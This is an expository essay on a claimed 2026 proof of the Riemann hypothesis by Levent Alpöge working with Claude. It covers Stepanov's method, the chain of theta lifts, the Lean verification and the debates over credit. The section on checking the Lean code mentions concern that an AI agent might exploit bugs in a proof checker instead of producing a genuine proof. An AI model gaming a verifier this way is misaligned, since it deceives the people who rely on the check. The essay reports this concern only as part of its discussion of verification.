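OpenAI's release included an argument that rules out Siegel zeros, the hypothetical real zeros very close to 1. A stronger theorem in the same release made that result redundant, so the argument was easy to overlook. Alpöge recognised it as a weak form of a method that Sergei Stepanov had invented in 1969. These are the main dated steps in his timeline:

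| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October | OpenAI's argument, which Alpöge connects with Stepanov's method |
| 9 October | A calculation showing that derivatives of a theta function are divisible by high powers of certain primes |
| From 19 October | A short new proof of a known analogue of the Riemann hypothesis |
| 20 October | A final switch to a weighted sum over primes |
| 16 November | The generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions |

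The first and last dates are 41 days apart, but the critic Gary Marcus wrote that Alpöge and Claude had worked on the problem "over a period of months". Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Quanta Magazine also described months of expert-guided work.

The longer figure probably refers to the whole collaboration. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had worked together with great breadth "in recent months", which would include the Jacobian counterexample in July and the work on fluids. This proof cannot have taken months, because it started from an argument that OpenAI released on 6 October. Alpöge was also not working on it full time, since he and his co-authors were finishing the fluid proofs they posted on 20 November.

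The expert directed Claude for about six weeks, but he had been preparing for the problem for years. As a student, he had planned to try to prove the hypothesis decades later and had tried to learn every tool that might help.

### How Stepanov used repeated zeros

Stepanov's method gave an elementary proof of a theorem that André Weil had proved in the 1940s with much more advanced tools. The theorem is the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. The simplest finite fields are the numbers modulo a prime q, where counting returns to 0 after q − 1.

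For example, we can count the values of x for which f(x) = x³ + x + 1 is a nonzero square. Modulo 7, the nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4. As x runs from 0 to 6, f(x) takes the values 1, 3, 4, 3, 6, 5 and 6, so the count is 2. About half of the numbers modulo q are squares, so we expect a count near q/2. Weil's theorem implies that the count differs from q/2 by at most a constant times √q.

Stepanov's way of limiting the count has three steps:

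1. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros. If each zero occurs at least m times, as 3 occurs twice in (x − 3)², there are at most D/m different zeros. The number of times a zero occurs is its multiplicity.
2. Construct a polynomial that has a zero of multiplicity at least m at every x we want to count. The count is then at most D/m.
3. Keep D small by using the fact that x^q = x for every x modulo q, so that a very high power of x acts like a low one at the points that matter.

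The result is

count ≤ q/2 + a·m + b·q/m

where a and b depend only on the degree of f. If q is about a million and m is 1, the last term is about a million times b, so the bound is useless. If m is 1,000, the two error terms are about 1,000a and 1,000b. The best choice of m is therefore around √q. Applying the same argument to the values of f that are not squares gives a matching lower limit.

Derivatives identify repeated zeros. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2x − 6, are both zero at x = 3. Whole numbers have no useful derivative. Suppose a rule gave each whole number n a derivative n′ and obeyed the usual sum and product laws. Since 1 × 1 = 1, the product law gives 1′ = 1′ + 1′, so 1′ = 0. Every positive whole number is a sum of 1s, so its derivative is also 0.

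Alpöge described OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's method "without multiplicity", which corresponds to m = 1. To prove the full hypothesis, he needed a way to get the effect of a large m without using derivatives.

### The toy setting

Alpöge first combined two ideas in what he called a toy setting, one of which he considered "already new and shocking". The note does not identify them, but the timeline suggests they were a determinant like the one in OpenAI's argument and a short identity for finite fields.

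The identity concerns a sum T = Σ t(x) over all x modulo q, where the values t(x) vary in sign or direction and should largely cancel, leaving a total of about √q. Alpöge multiplied k copies of t together and joined neighbouring variables in a chain:

x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + xₖ₋₁xₖ

He then added up waves whose phases depend on this expression. Adding them in one order leaves only the cases where the expression is divisible by q, which give a total written qN. Adding them in another order gives Tᵏ plus a remainder R, so

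qN = Tᵏ + R

Standard estimates show that R is about as large as (√q)ᵏ, apart from a factor that does not grow with k. Geometry shows that qN and Tᵏ have opposite signs, so Tᵏ can't be larger than R in size. If T were twice √q, then Tᵏ would be larger than (√q)ᵏ by a factor of 2ᵏ, which is impossible once k is large enough. (This is a simplified version of Alpöge's sketch.)

According to Alpöge, the identity gives a very simple proof of results by Weil and Pierre Deligne that mathematicians had regarded as among their greatest triumphs. A long chain magnifies any excess in T until it contradicts the estimate for R. To apply this argument to the ordinary primes, he looked for a similar chain among automorphic forms, which are functions with a large group of symmetries.

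### A chain of √X theta lifts

Theta lifts are a way to move from one group of symmetries to another. The simplest theta function is

θ(t) = 1 + 2e^(−πt) + 2e^(−4πt) + 2e^(−9πt) + …

and it satisfies θ(1/t) = √t · θ(t). More general theta functions depend on two sets of variables, each with its own symmetries. Multiplying an automorphic form in the first set by such a function, then integrating over that set, produces an automorphic form in the second set. This operation is a theta lift. The output can be the input for another lift, so lifts can form a chain.

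Alpöge and Claude first found a determinant that behaved as if it had multiplicity two, and they saw that more lifts would give more multiplicity. Claude then suggested using a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X.

Alpöge thought this suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he also asked what else the length could be. The length looks natural in hindsight, because Stepanov's multiplicity is also about the square root of the relevant number. Letting the chain grow without limit was bolder, since number theorists usually work with one or a few lifts.

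The sum in question is

G(X) = Σ Λ(n)(X/n − 1) − X log X + (1 + γ)X

where n runs up to X, Λ is the von Mangoldt function and γ is about 0.577. For X = 1,000,000, the sum over n is about 12.2 million, and the Riemann hypothesis forces G(X) to lie between about −44 and 48. A zero with real part β adds a wave that grows like X^β, so it is enough to show that G(X) grows no faster than X^(1/2 + ε) for every positive ε. Only an upper limit is needed, because a wave that reaches far below zero would also rise far above it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) places the main difficulty of the proof in this upper limit.

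Baiying Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, derives it by estimating one volume in two ways. Liu's version uses a related sum divided by its length x and includes an extra factor that stops the wave from a supposed zero from cancelling. In the outline below, R is the excess in that sum, after rescaling:

1. Build a large family of automorphic forms in which R appears. The family spans nearly all of a space with D dimensions.
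2. Apply a chain of m theta lifts and measure the volume of the box whose edges are the lifted forms. The logarithm of this volume is at most D(A − mR + E₁), where A is a common scale and E₁ is an error.
3. Show that the volume cannot be too small, for roughly the same reason that a nonzero whole number cannot be closer to 0 than 1 is. Its logarithm is at least D(A − E₂), where E₂ is another error.
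4. Compare the two limits. D and A drop out, which leaves R ≤ (E₁ + E₂)/m.

After rescaling, the errors grow more slowly than any fixed power of x, and m is about √x, so R is at most about x^(−1/2 + ε), as the hypothesis requires. The error is divided by the number of lifts, just as it is divided by the multiplicity in Stepanov's bound.

The construction is enormous. For x = 1,000,000, Liu uses 1,024 lifts, because m is the smallest power of two that is at least √x. One of the groups consists of matrices with more than 10³⁰ rows. Step 3 takes up about half of the paper and uses Galois representations, which record the symmetries of the roots of polynomials.

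### Which ideas came from whom

| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| Counting with repeated zeros | Stepanov |
| Theta lifts, Galois representations and most other tools | Earlier number theorists |
| A determinant argument like Stepanov's method with multiplicity one | OpenAI's model |
| Recognising the connection with Stepanov | Alpöge |
| Combining the ideas in the toy setting and looking for an automorphic counterpart | Alpöge, working with Claude |
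| A determinant with multiplicity two | Alpöge and Claude |
| A chain of about √X lifts | Claude |
| Most of the later technical work | Claude |

Alpöge wrote that he "guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting" and that Claude then "far outpaced" him "near the finish line". By his account, he supplied the approach and Claude did most of the work of turning it into a proof.

It is harder to say who found the decisive step. The proof needs both theta lifts, as a substitute for multiplicity, and a chain whose length grows like √X. Alpöge credits the length to Claude, but writes that ideas in the toy setting "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", which could mean that either of them had the idea. The full conversations would help settle this, but Alpöge has published only selected moments.

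The origin of OpenAI's part is also uncertain, because most of the October prompts are unpublished and a mathematician at OpenAI may have helped its model find the argument about Siegel zeros. Alpöge praised the "taste" of the people at OpenAI who chose to include that argument, but did not praise them for finding it.

### Checking 17 million lines

No person could check the Lean archive by reading it. It contains 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. Maier reports that it has about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

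Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement dated 21 November, answers all four:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? The theorem uses the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
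2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that exact statement? Volunteers isolated Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof.

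The first question had once exposed a possible problem. The zeta function has no ordinary value at s = 1, but Lean assigns it one. If that value had been 0, an early version of Mathlib's statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts that David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed the value is about −0.98, and that the statement now excludes s = 1 anyway. The essay describes the people who wrote and vetted the definition as the proof's effective referees because, before the proof existed, they had done the part of the checking that needs human judgment.

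The fourth question had become more urgent in 2026. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen one try this unasked. Breitner had just written con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes standard set theory. Both con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, accepted Alpöge's proof.

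In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results that those theorems rely on.

A further audit, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), examined how parts of the archive depend on each other. If an intermediate definition turned out to be trivially true, a reader would learn less from the steps that use it. The theorem would still hold, because Lean checked the whole proof and the final statement of the Riemann hypothesis comes from Mathlib.

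### How much people understand so far

On 23 November, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Shorter and more readable versions then appeared quickly:

| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | 17.4 million lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | 13 hypotheses behind the main inequality |
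| Luke Sernau's compact Lean code, 25 November | 112,827 lines | Nothing |
| Liu's written proof | About 700 pages | Nothing, according to Liu |
| Holtz's derivation, 2 December | Short | The main arithmetic bound |

Sernau worked with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic on a compact edition that proves the same five theorems in less than a hundredth of the space. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. But Sernau wrote that no mathematician had read the code through, so shortening the proof was not enough to make it understood.

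Liu's paper follows the arrangement of Sernau's readable edition but relies only on published mathematics and never refers to the Lean code, so a specialist can study the argument without Lean. Codex and Claude helped with drafting, reasoning and auditing, and Liu thanks a reader for pointing out an error. As in the Navier–Stokes case, the Lean check does not cover the written proof, so mathematicians will have to review it separately.

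*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation from an average of a weighted sum over certain primes. It clarifies the last part of the argument, where an upper limit on primes excludes zeros, but does not derive the arithmetic bound that this part requires. Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems, also left the central inequality as the main gap. Outsiders therefore seem to have understood the end of the proof before its core. Three days after the Lean communities certified the proof, Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed an open collaboration to write a version that people can read.

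Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge who works on Galois representations, spoke about the proof there on 1 December. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the lecture theatre. A specialist could present the subject to colleagues 11 days after the release, but he could do so without having checked hundreds of pages of estimates.

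Mathematicians can use the theorem before they understand its proof. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis. Those that need only the versions Alpöge proved no longer depend on an assumption. But adapting the method to a new problem requires knowing why the chain works.

### Marcus's objections

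In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, written two days after the announcement, Gary Marcus (2026) accepted the result but objected to how people on social media described it. He argued that current AI could not have found the proof on its own and that, as far as he had heard, it had introduced no new techniques or concepts.

Marcus was right that Claude did not work alone. Alpöge recognised the useful part of OpenAI's release, worked out the toy case and chose where to look for its counterpart. But Marcus inferred that the AI needed this help partly from the fact that a mathematician had guided it. That fact doesn't show that the help was necessary, because an expert may only make success faster.

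Alpöge's account supports the stronger claim better for the early steps than for the later ones. He describes himself as "out of my element" once the proof moved into automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, so he could have corrected few technical mistakes there. Predictions about what AI cannot do had also been poor. Mowshowitz notes that shortly before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035. Claude itself put the chance of a proof within about 40 days at 0.05 percent.

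Marcus's remark about techniques was reasonable on 22 November, when almost nobody had explained the argument, but it was out of date by 29 November. That day, Liu and the startup AxiomMath independently released proofs of the extended Riemann hypothesis for the zeta functions of two large classes of number fields. Both used the theta-lift determinant strategy, although they handled the fields differently. The strategy is a new technique in the ordinary sense because others can reuse it to prove theorems its inventors had not proved.

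Most of the proof's ingredients are old. Torres reports that Filippo Nuccio saw the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and that Tao, on a first look, found in it much of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems linking automorphic forms with Galois representations. "Recombination" fits that description. But using a growing chain of lifts in place of multiplicity appears to be new to the field, though specialists have had only two weeks to look for precedents.

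Marcus also called the proof "hardly elegant" because it ran to 250,000 pages, a figure Alpöge had given for a prose version he chose not to publish. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called the figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. That is still extremely long, but Sernau's and Liu's versions show that most of the length was unnecessary, so it is a poor basis for judging the idea.

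His point about Lean and Mathlib is stronger, because they let mathematicians trust the result within a day and few other subjects have comparable tools. It is unclear whether they also helped Claude find the argument, because Alpöge's note does not describe how he and Claude used Lean during the search.

### The missing run without an expert

As of early December, nobody appears to have reported a run in which Claude started from OpenAI's argument and tried to prove the hypothesis without Alpöge. The closest comparison is Jarred Sumner's earlier attempt without expert guidance, which Anthropic says produced only an unintended result, the theorem on two thirds of the zeros.

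The difference in outcome cannot be credited to Alpöge alone. Sumner's sessions took place before OpenAI released its argument, so Claude did not have the starting point that Alpöge used. The versions of Claude may also have differed, and Anthropic has not said how much computing power the November proof took.

Anthropic's list of ideas that Claude dropped in the earlier attempt includes a "theta tower", with the verdict "no escape". If that idea was related to Alpöge's chain of lifts, Alpöge helped partly by giving Claude a reason to continue where it had previously stopped. But the resemblance may be only in the name, because a theta tower normally means the lifts of one form to larger and larger groups, whereas in Alpöge's chain each lift starts from the result of the one before.

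Anthropic could test this by giving fresh copies of the October model different amounts of help:

| What the model receives | What a success would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the Riemann hypothesis | The model needed neither OpenAI's argument nor an expert |
| OpenAI's argument about Siegel zeros as well | The model could recognise its value without Alpöge |
| The remark that this is Stepanov's method without multiplicity as well | Alpöge's recognition was the main hint |
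| The toy identity as well | The model also needed the approach he developed |

As with a rerun of the Jacobian counterexample, the copies would have to work without web access, and researchers would need several runs at each level. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with more time.

There is also no comparable attempt without the AI. Alpöge had expected to spend decades preparing for the problem, but he completed the proof in six weeks using mathematics he had not mastered, so he probably would not have found it soon by himself. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page proof attempt without AI, which Landymore reports took more than a decade. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted the draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had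 used AI models to find problems in it.

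## Whether models have produced new theory, and who gets the credit

Gary Marcus remarked that AI had brought no new concepts to the Riemann proof. Others had already made the same claim about AI mathematics in general. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, sorted the successes up to August into two kinds. Some were counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. In the others, models applied known techniques where specialists had not thought of using them.

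The essay accepts that finding an unexpected connection is a form of creativity. But much of mathematics consists of identifying the objects that matter to a question and developing a theory of them. No model had yet built a substantial new conceptual framework in this way, although the essay predicts that one will do so "sooner rather than later".

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had taken a more optimistic view in May. He told Castelvecchi that a year earlier people had suspected that language models could never go beyond their training data. After results such as the proof of problem 1196, he thought it was only a matter of time before AI made high-level contributions by itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports that he expects progress in other sciences too, because OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics.

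The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted in July that within a few years AI would also propose new conjectures and insightful definitions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that correct proofs alone do not justify this prediction.

Both sides expect models to build theories eventually, but they disagree about how well success with proofs predicts when. Developers can train a model on proofs because a checker can immediately verify whether an attempt worked, and definitions have no such checker. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, adds that a program trained to rank ideas learns an existing standard of quality, whereas the value of a definition depends on what people later build with it. These are good reasons to expect models to produce theories later than proofs, but they do not show that models cannot produce them,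 and Collas knows of nothing that would prevent it.

### What would count as new theory

New theory must change what questions people can ask and what methods they can use, which suggests two tests for a new concept. People should be able to state it without mentioning the problem that prompted it, and they should have used it on other kinds of questions. A model deserves the credit only if the concept also came from the model.

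Ernst Kummer's work on factorisation in the 1840s passes both tests. Among the numbers a + b√−5, with a and b whole, 6 factors in two ways:

6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

None of these four factors splits any further, so factorisation is not unique. Kummer, who worked with other number systems that have the same defect, introduced "ideal" factors that need not be numbers in the system. Here three of them, P, Q and R, are enough. 2 factors as P × P, 3 as Q × R, 1 + √−5 as P × Q, and 1 − √−5 as P × R. Both products then contain P twice and Q and R once each.

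Kummer used ideal factors to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for every odd prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. In 1871 Richard Dedekind turned ideal factors into the modern concept of an ideal, which applies to every number field. Mathematicians have used ideals throughout algebra, and the OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture depends on them.

Proving a theorem can be the easy part once someone has found the right concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a favourite result from his own research that takes only a few pages to prove after the preliminaries.

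### Results since August

In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) found "some tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's October papers but thought they had made "barely a dent" in the general problems of the Langlands program. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expected mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas once they understood them. These opinions are compatible because an idea can be clever and reusable without being a framework.

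The growing chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof is a stronger candidate for new theory. Mathematicians can describe it without mentioning the zeta function, and within nine days two groups had used it for other number fields. But both groups were still proving versions of the same hypothesis. Alpöge also found the setting in which the chain made sense, so the concept did not come from Claude alone.

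On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant had made in the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A program can compute the determinant of an n × n table using a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that no program can do this for the permanent.

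According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least exp(c · (log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. This equals

n^(c · (log n)^(1/3))

The exponent grows with n, so the number of operations eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, and the best known method needs about 2ⁿ operations. Valiant supplied the concepts in the question, so any new theory must be in the method of proof. The method would be a good candidate for new theory if it also gave bounds for other problems, but less than two weeks have passed, so it is too early to tell.

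Two November proposals in physics, listed in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), sound more like new frameworks. One would combine gravity with quantum mechanics, and the other would define the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a grid of points. A Lean check could confirm the mathematics of such a framework but not that it describes nature. VentureBeat also notes that people still supply the initial strategies in this kind of research.

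The exotic spheres of 4 December could be more important for this question. If the proof's method of telling them apart from the ordinary sphere also distinguishes other four-dimensional spaces, it could change the subject as ideals changed number theory.

No result since August clearly passes both tests. This is weak evidence about what models can do, because new theory can take decades to develop and OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly asked their models to settle existing questions. More than 20 years separated Kummer's first ideal factors from Dedekind's ideals.

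In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about critics who respond to every advance by naming something else AI has not yet done. His complaint does not apply to the August essay, which set its standard before the October and November results. But "substantial" is vague enough that critics could raise the standard later, so it would help if they said now which result would change their minds.

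### Proofs as a by-product

Some mathematicians think the debate over what models can prove misses the purpose of mathematics. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) lists several goals of the subject, including solving problems, developing theories and training students. Progress on one usually brought progress on the others, so people could judge how well a field was doing by the problems its mathematicians solved. Tao expects AI to weaken this link, in line with Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

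Tao divides problem solving into five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. People or programs verify it.
3. Someone writes a clear account of it.
4. Other mathematicians accept it and use it in their own work.
5. Textbooks present it in its most natural form, connected to related results.

AI and Lean have greatly accelerated the first two. The last three make up digestion, and Tao warns that proofs will accumulate faster than people can digest them. Better AI writing may help less than one would expect, because polished machine text can make every step look equally easy. Human authors tend to take more care over the steps they found difficult, which shows readers where to slow down.

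Tao suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Alpöge could not have given such a talk when he announced the Riemann proof. One expert told Quanta Magazine that his note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. But releasing the code let others start explaining the proof within days. Tao's rule therefore seems better suited to journals than to the first release of a computer-checked proof.

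On 11 September, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". They argued that famous problems are valuable partly for the methods people develop while working on them, and that hurried announcements leave no time to isolate new methods or cite earlier work.

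Collas makes a similar argument in economic terms. Theorems and proofs are the "residue" of mathematics, and its product is human understanding, which each person has to rebuild. AI makes the residue easy to produce, but it doesn't supply the years of reading and teaching that turn theorems and proofs into understanding.

Collas also gives an example of the damage the medallists fear that did not involve AI. William Thurston proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, so quickly that mathematicians began advising each other to avoid the subject. Within a couple of years the field had emptied, although by Thurston's account plenty remained to be discovered. This one case shows that a fast supply of correct results can drive people away, though not how common this is.

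The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and build on. In the past, the two normally came together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without understanding its main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a solution needs both, so OpenAI had given an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but perhaps not a solution.

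The distinction is useful, but an answer can become a solution quickly, as the Jacobian counterexample did. That result was famous, however, and few of the October papers will receive as much attention.

### Objections to the declaration

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) rejects the idea that understanding is the right goal for every mathematician. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while for others it is the reverse. He did not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, including himself, that their temperament was wrong.

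Two further replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they blame universities and journals too little, since both spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published.

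András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge, whoever makes the discoveries. He compares proposals to keep AI away from certain problems to cancer researchers refusing a quick cure because they learn more from running experiments. If the problems matter to the public, excluding AI delays a benefit, and if they do not, it is unclear why the public should pay for the work.

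The argument is strong against a ban, but the medallists did not ask for one. The comparison with medicine is weaker. A cure helps patients who do not understand it, but a proof that nobody understands often has little use beyond establishing that a theorem is true. Juhász partly anticipates this by assuming that the AI provides a readable proof whose techniques others can study. Under that assumption, he and Tao disagree more about whether people will get a good result without changing the incentives than about what a good result looks like.

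Bessis recalls announcing a theorem on the last slide of a talk without writing out a proof, hoping that someone else would develop it. He later realised that claiming credit for the result had removed the incentive for anyone to write it up. A machine's unexplained proof could have the same effect. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit traditionally given to a new proof.

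### Subtracting what AI can reproduce

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes another change to what earns credit. Evaluators would disregard every part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The author would keep credit for contributions the tools could not replace, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept.

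In an invented example, a university has n exams, each of which clashes with at most three others, and a paper proves that at least n/4 of them can take place at the same time. The proof colours the exams one by one, giving each a colour that no clashing exam already has. At most three colours are unavailable each time, so four are enough. Exams of the same colour never clash, and the most common colour covers at least n/4 exams. The paper also shows that n/4 is the best possible guarantee, because the exams might form groups of four in which every exam clashes with the other three.

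If this problem had been open, the evaluators would ask a standard model to produce each part 20 times, without seeing the paper, and subtract any part that it produced in at least half of the runs.

| Part of the paper | Who produced it | Successful runs out of 20 | Counts for the author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | The author | 0 | Yes |
| The idea of colouring the exams | The author | 3 | Yes |
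| The proof that four colours are enough, given that idea | A model | 20 | No |
| The example with groups of four | The author, after three weeks' work | 19 | No |
| The Lean code and the draft | A model | 20 | No |

The author also keeps credit for taking responsibility for the paper, but gets none for the three weeks of work on the example. However, the evaluators do not have to find out whether the author secretly used AI, because they compare every paper with the same tools. Guo considers this more reliable than trying to detect AI from the writing style.

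The outcome depends on how the evaluators divide the paper. If they asked the model for the whole theorem at once, it might succeed in only three runs, and they would subtract nothing. The outcome also depends on the date, because a model released a year later might find the colouring idea in 18 runs, leaving the author with credit only for the question. To be fair, evaluators would have to use the tools available when the author did the work.

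### Who signs the paper

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit and responsibility for people. Authors should disclose the tools they used, take full responsibility for correctness, and try to find and cite the earlier work behind an AI-assisted result. If they cannot trace all of it, they should say so.

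Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has signed the results it has posted since May as a company, without naming any human authors. Anthropic lists Claude as an author, while Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Collas objects that readers of OpenAI's ten papers from August have nobody to write to or invite to a seminar. OpenAI avoids crediting a machine, in line with the declaration, but it also hides the people who are supposed to take responsibility.

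David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta that an author has the idea, writes the text, answers questions and would be embarrassed by a mistake. A language model cannot fill all of these roles, but it can now have the idea. Gowers therefore thinks that nobody should receive credit for the solution to the unit distance problem, although the model used a great deal of human mathematics. The declaration does not handle such a case well, since it allows credit only for people and no person found the solution.

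More commonly, the mathematician supplies the approach but not the decisive step. In the invented conversation about the domino puzzle, the mathematician told the model to look for something that every domino keeps in balance, and the model proposed using two colours.

| Rule | The mathematician | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Author of the whole paper | No credit, but the paper discloses its use |
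| Guo's proposal | Credit for the hint, unless standard tools do as well without it | None |
| OpenAI's practice | Unnamed if employed by OpenAI, unclear otherwise | Unnamed |
| Anthropic's practice | Named only if listed alongside Claude | Named as an author |

The declaration may make the mathematician's contribution look larger than it was, because the list of authors would be the same if the model had only corrected the spelling. Readers would learn about the colours only from the disclosure. OpenAI's practice has the opposite effect, since an employee who supplied the approach would get no individual credit. An outsider might have to argue about credit afterwards, and the September dispute with Buckmaster shows how hard it can be to settle how much a company's result depends on other people's work.

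Anthropic's practice shows that the model made a major contribution, but not whether the mathematician should also be an author. For the August result on the zeta function, one paper carries Claude's name and another carries Alpöge's and Furman's. This was reasonable because the two mathematicians joined late, but it would be unfair to a mathematician whose hint had made the proof possible.

Guo's proposal is the only one of the four that tries to measure how much the hint contributed. Evaluators would compare runs with and without the hint, and a hint that made no difference would get no credit, however clever it seemed.

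Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers, separates some of the roles Holmes listed. According to Quanta, a person must take responsibility for each paper, often under the label "Contributed by", and state how much of the text AI wrote and how much of it the contributor understands. The mathematician in the domino example could truthfully claim to understand everything, and readers would still not learn who thought of the two colours.
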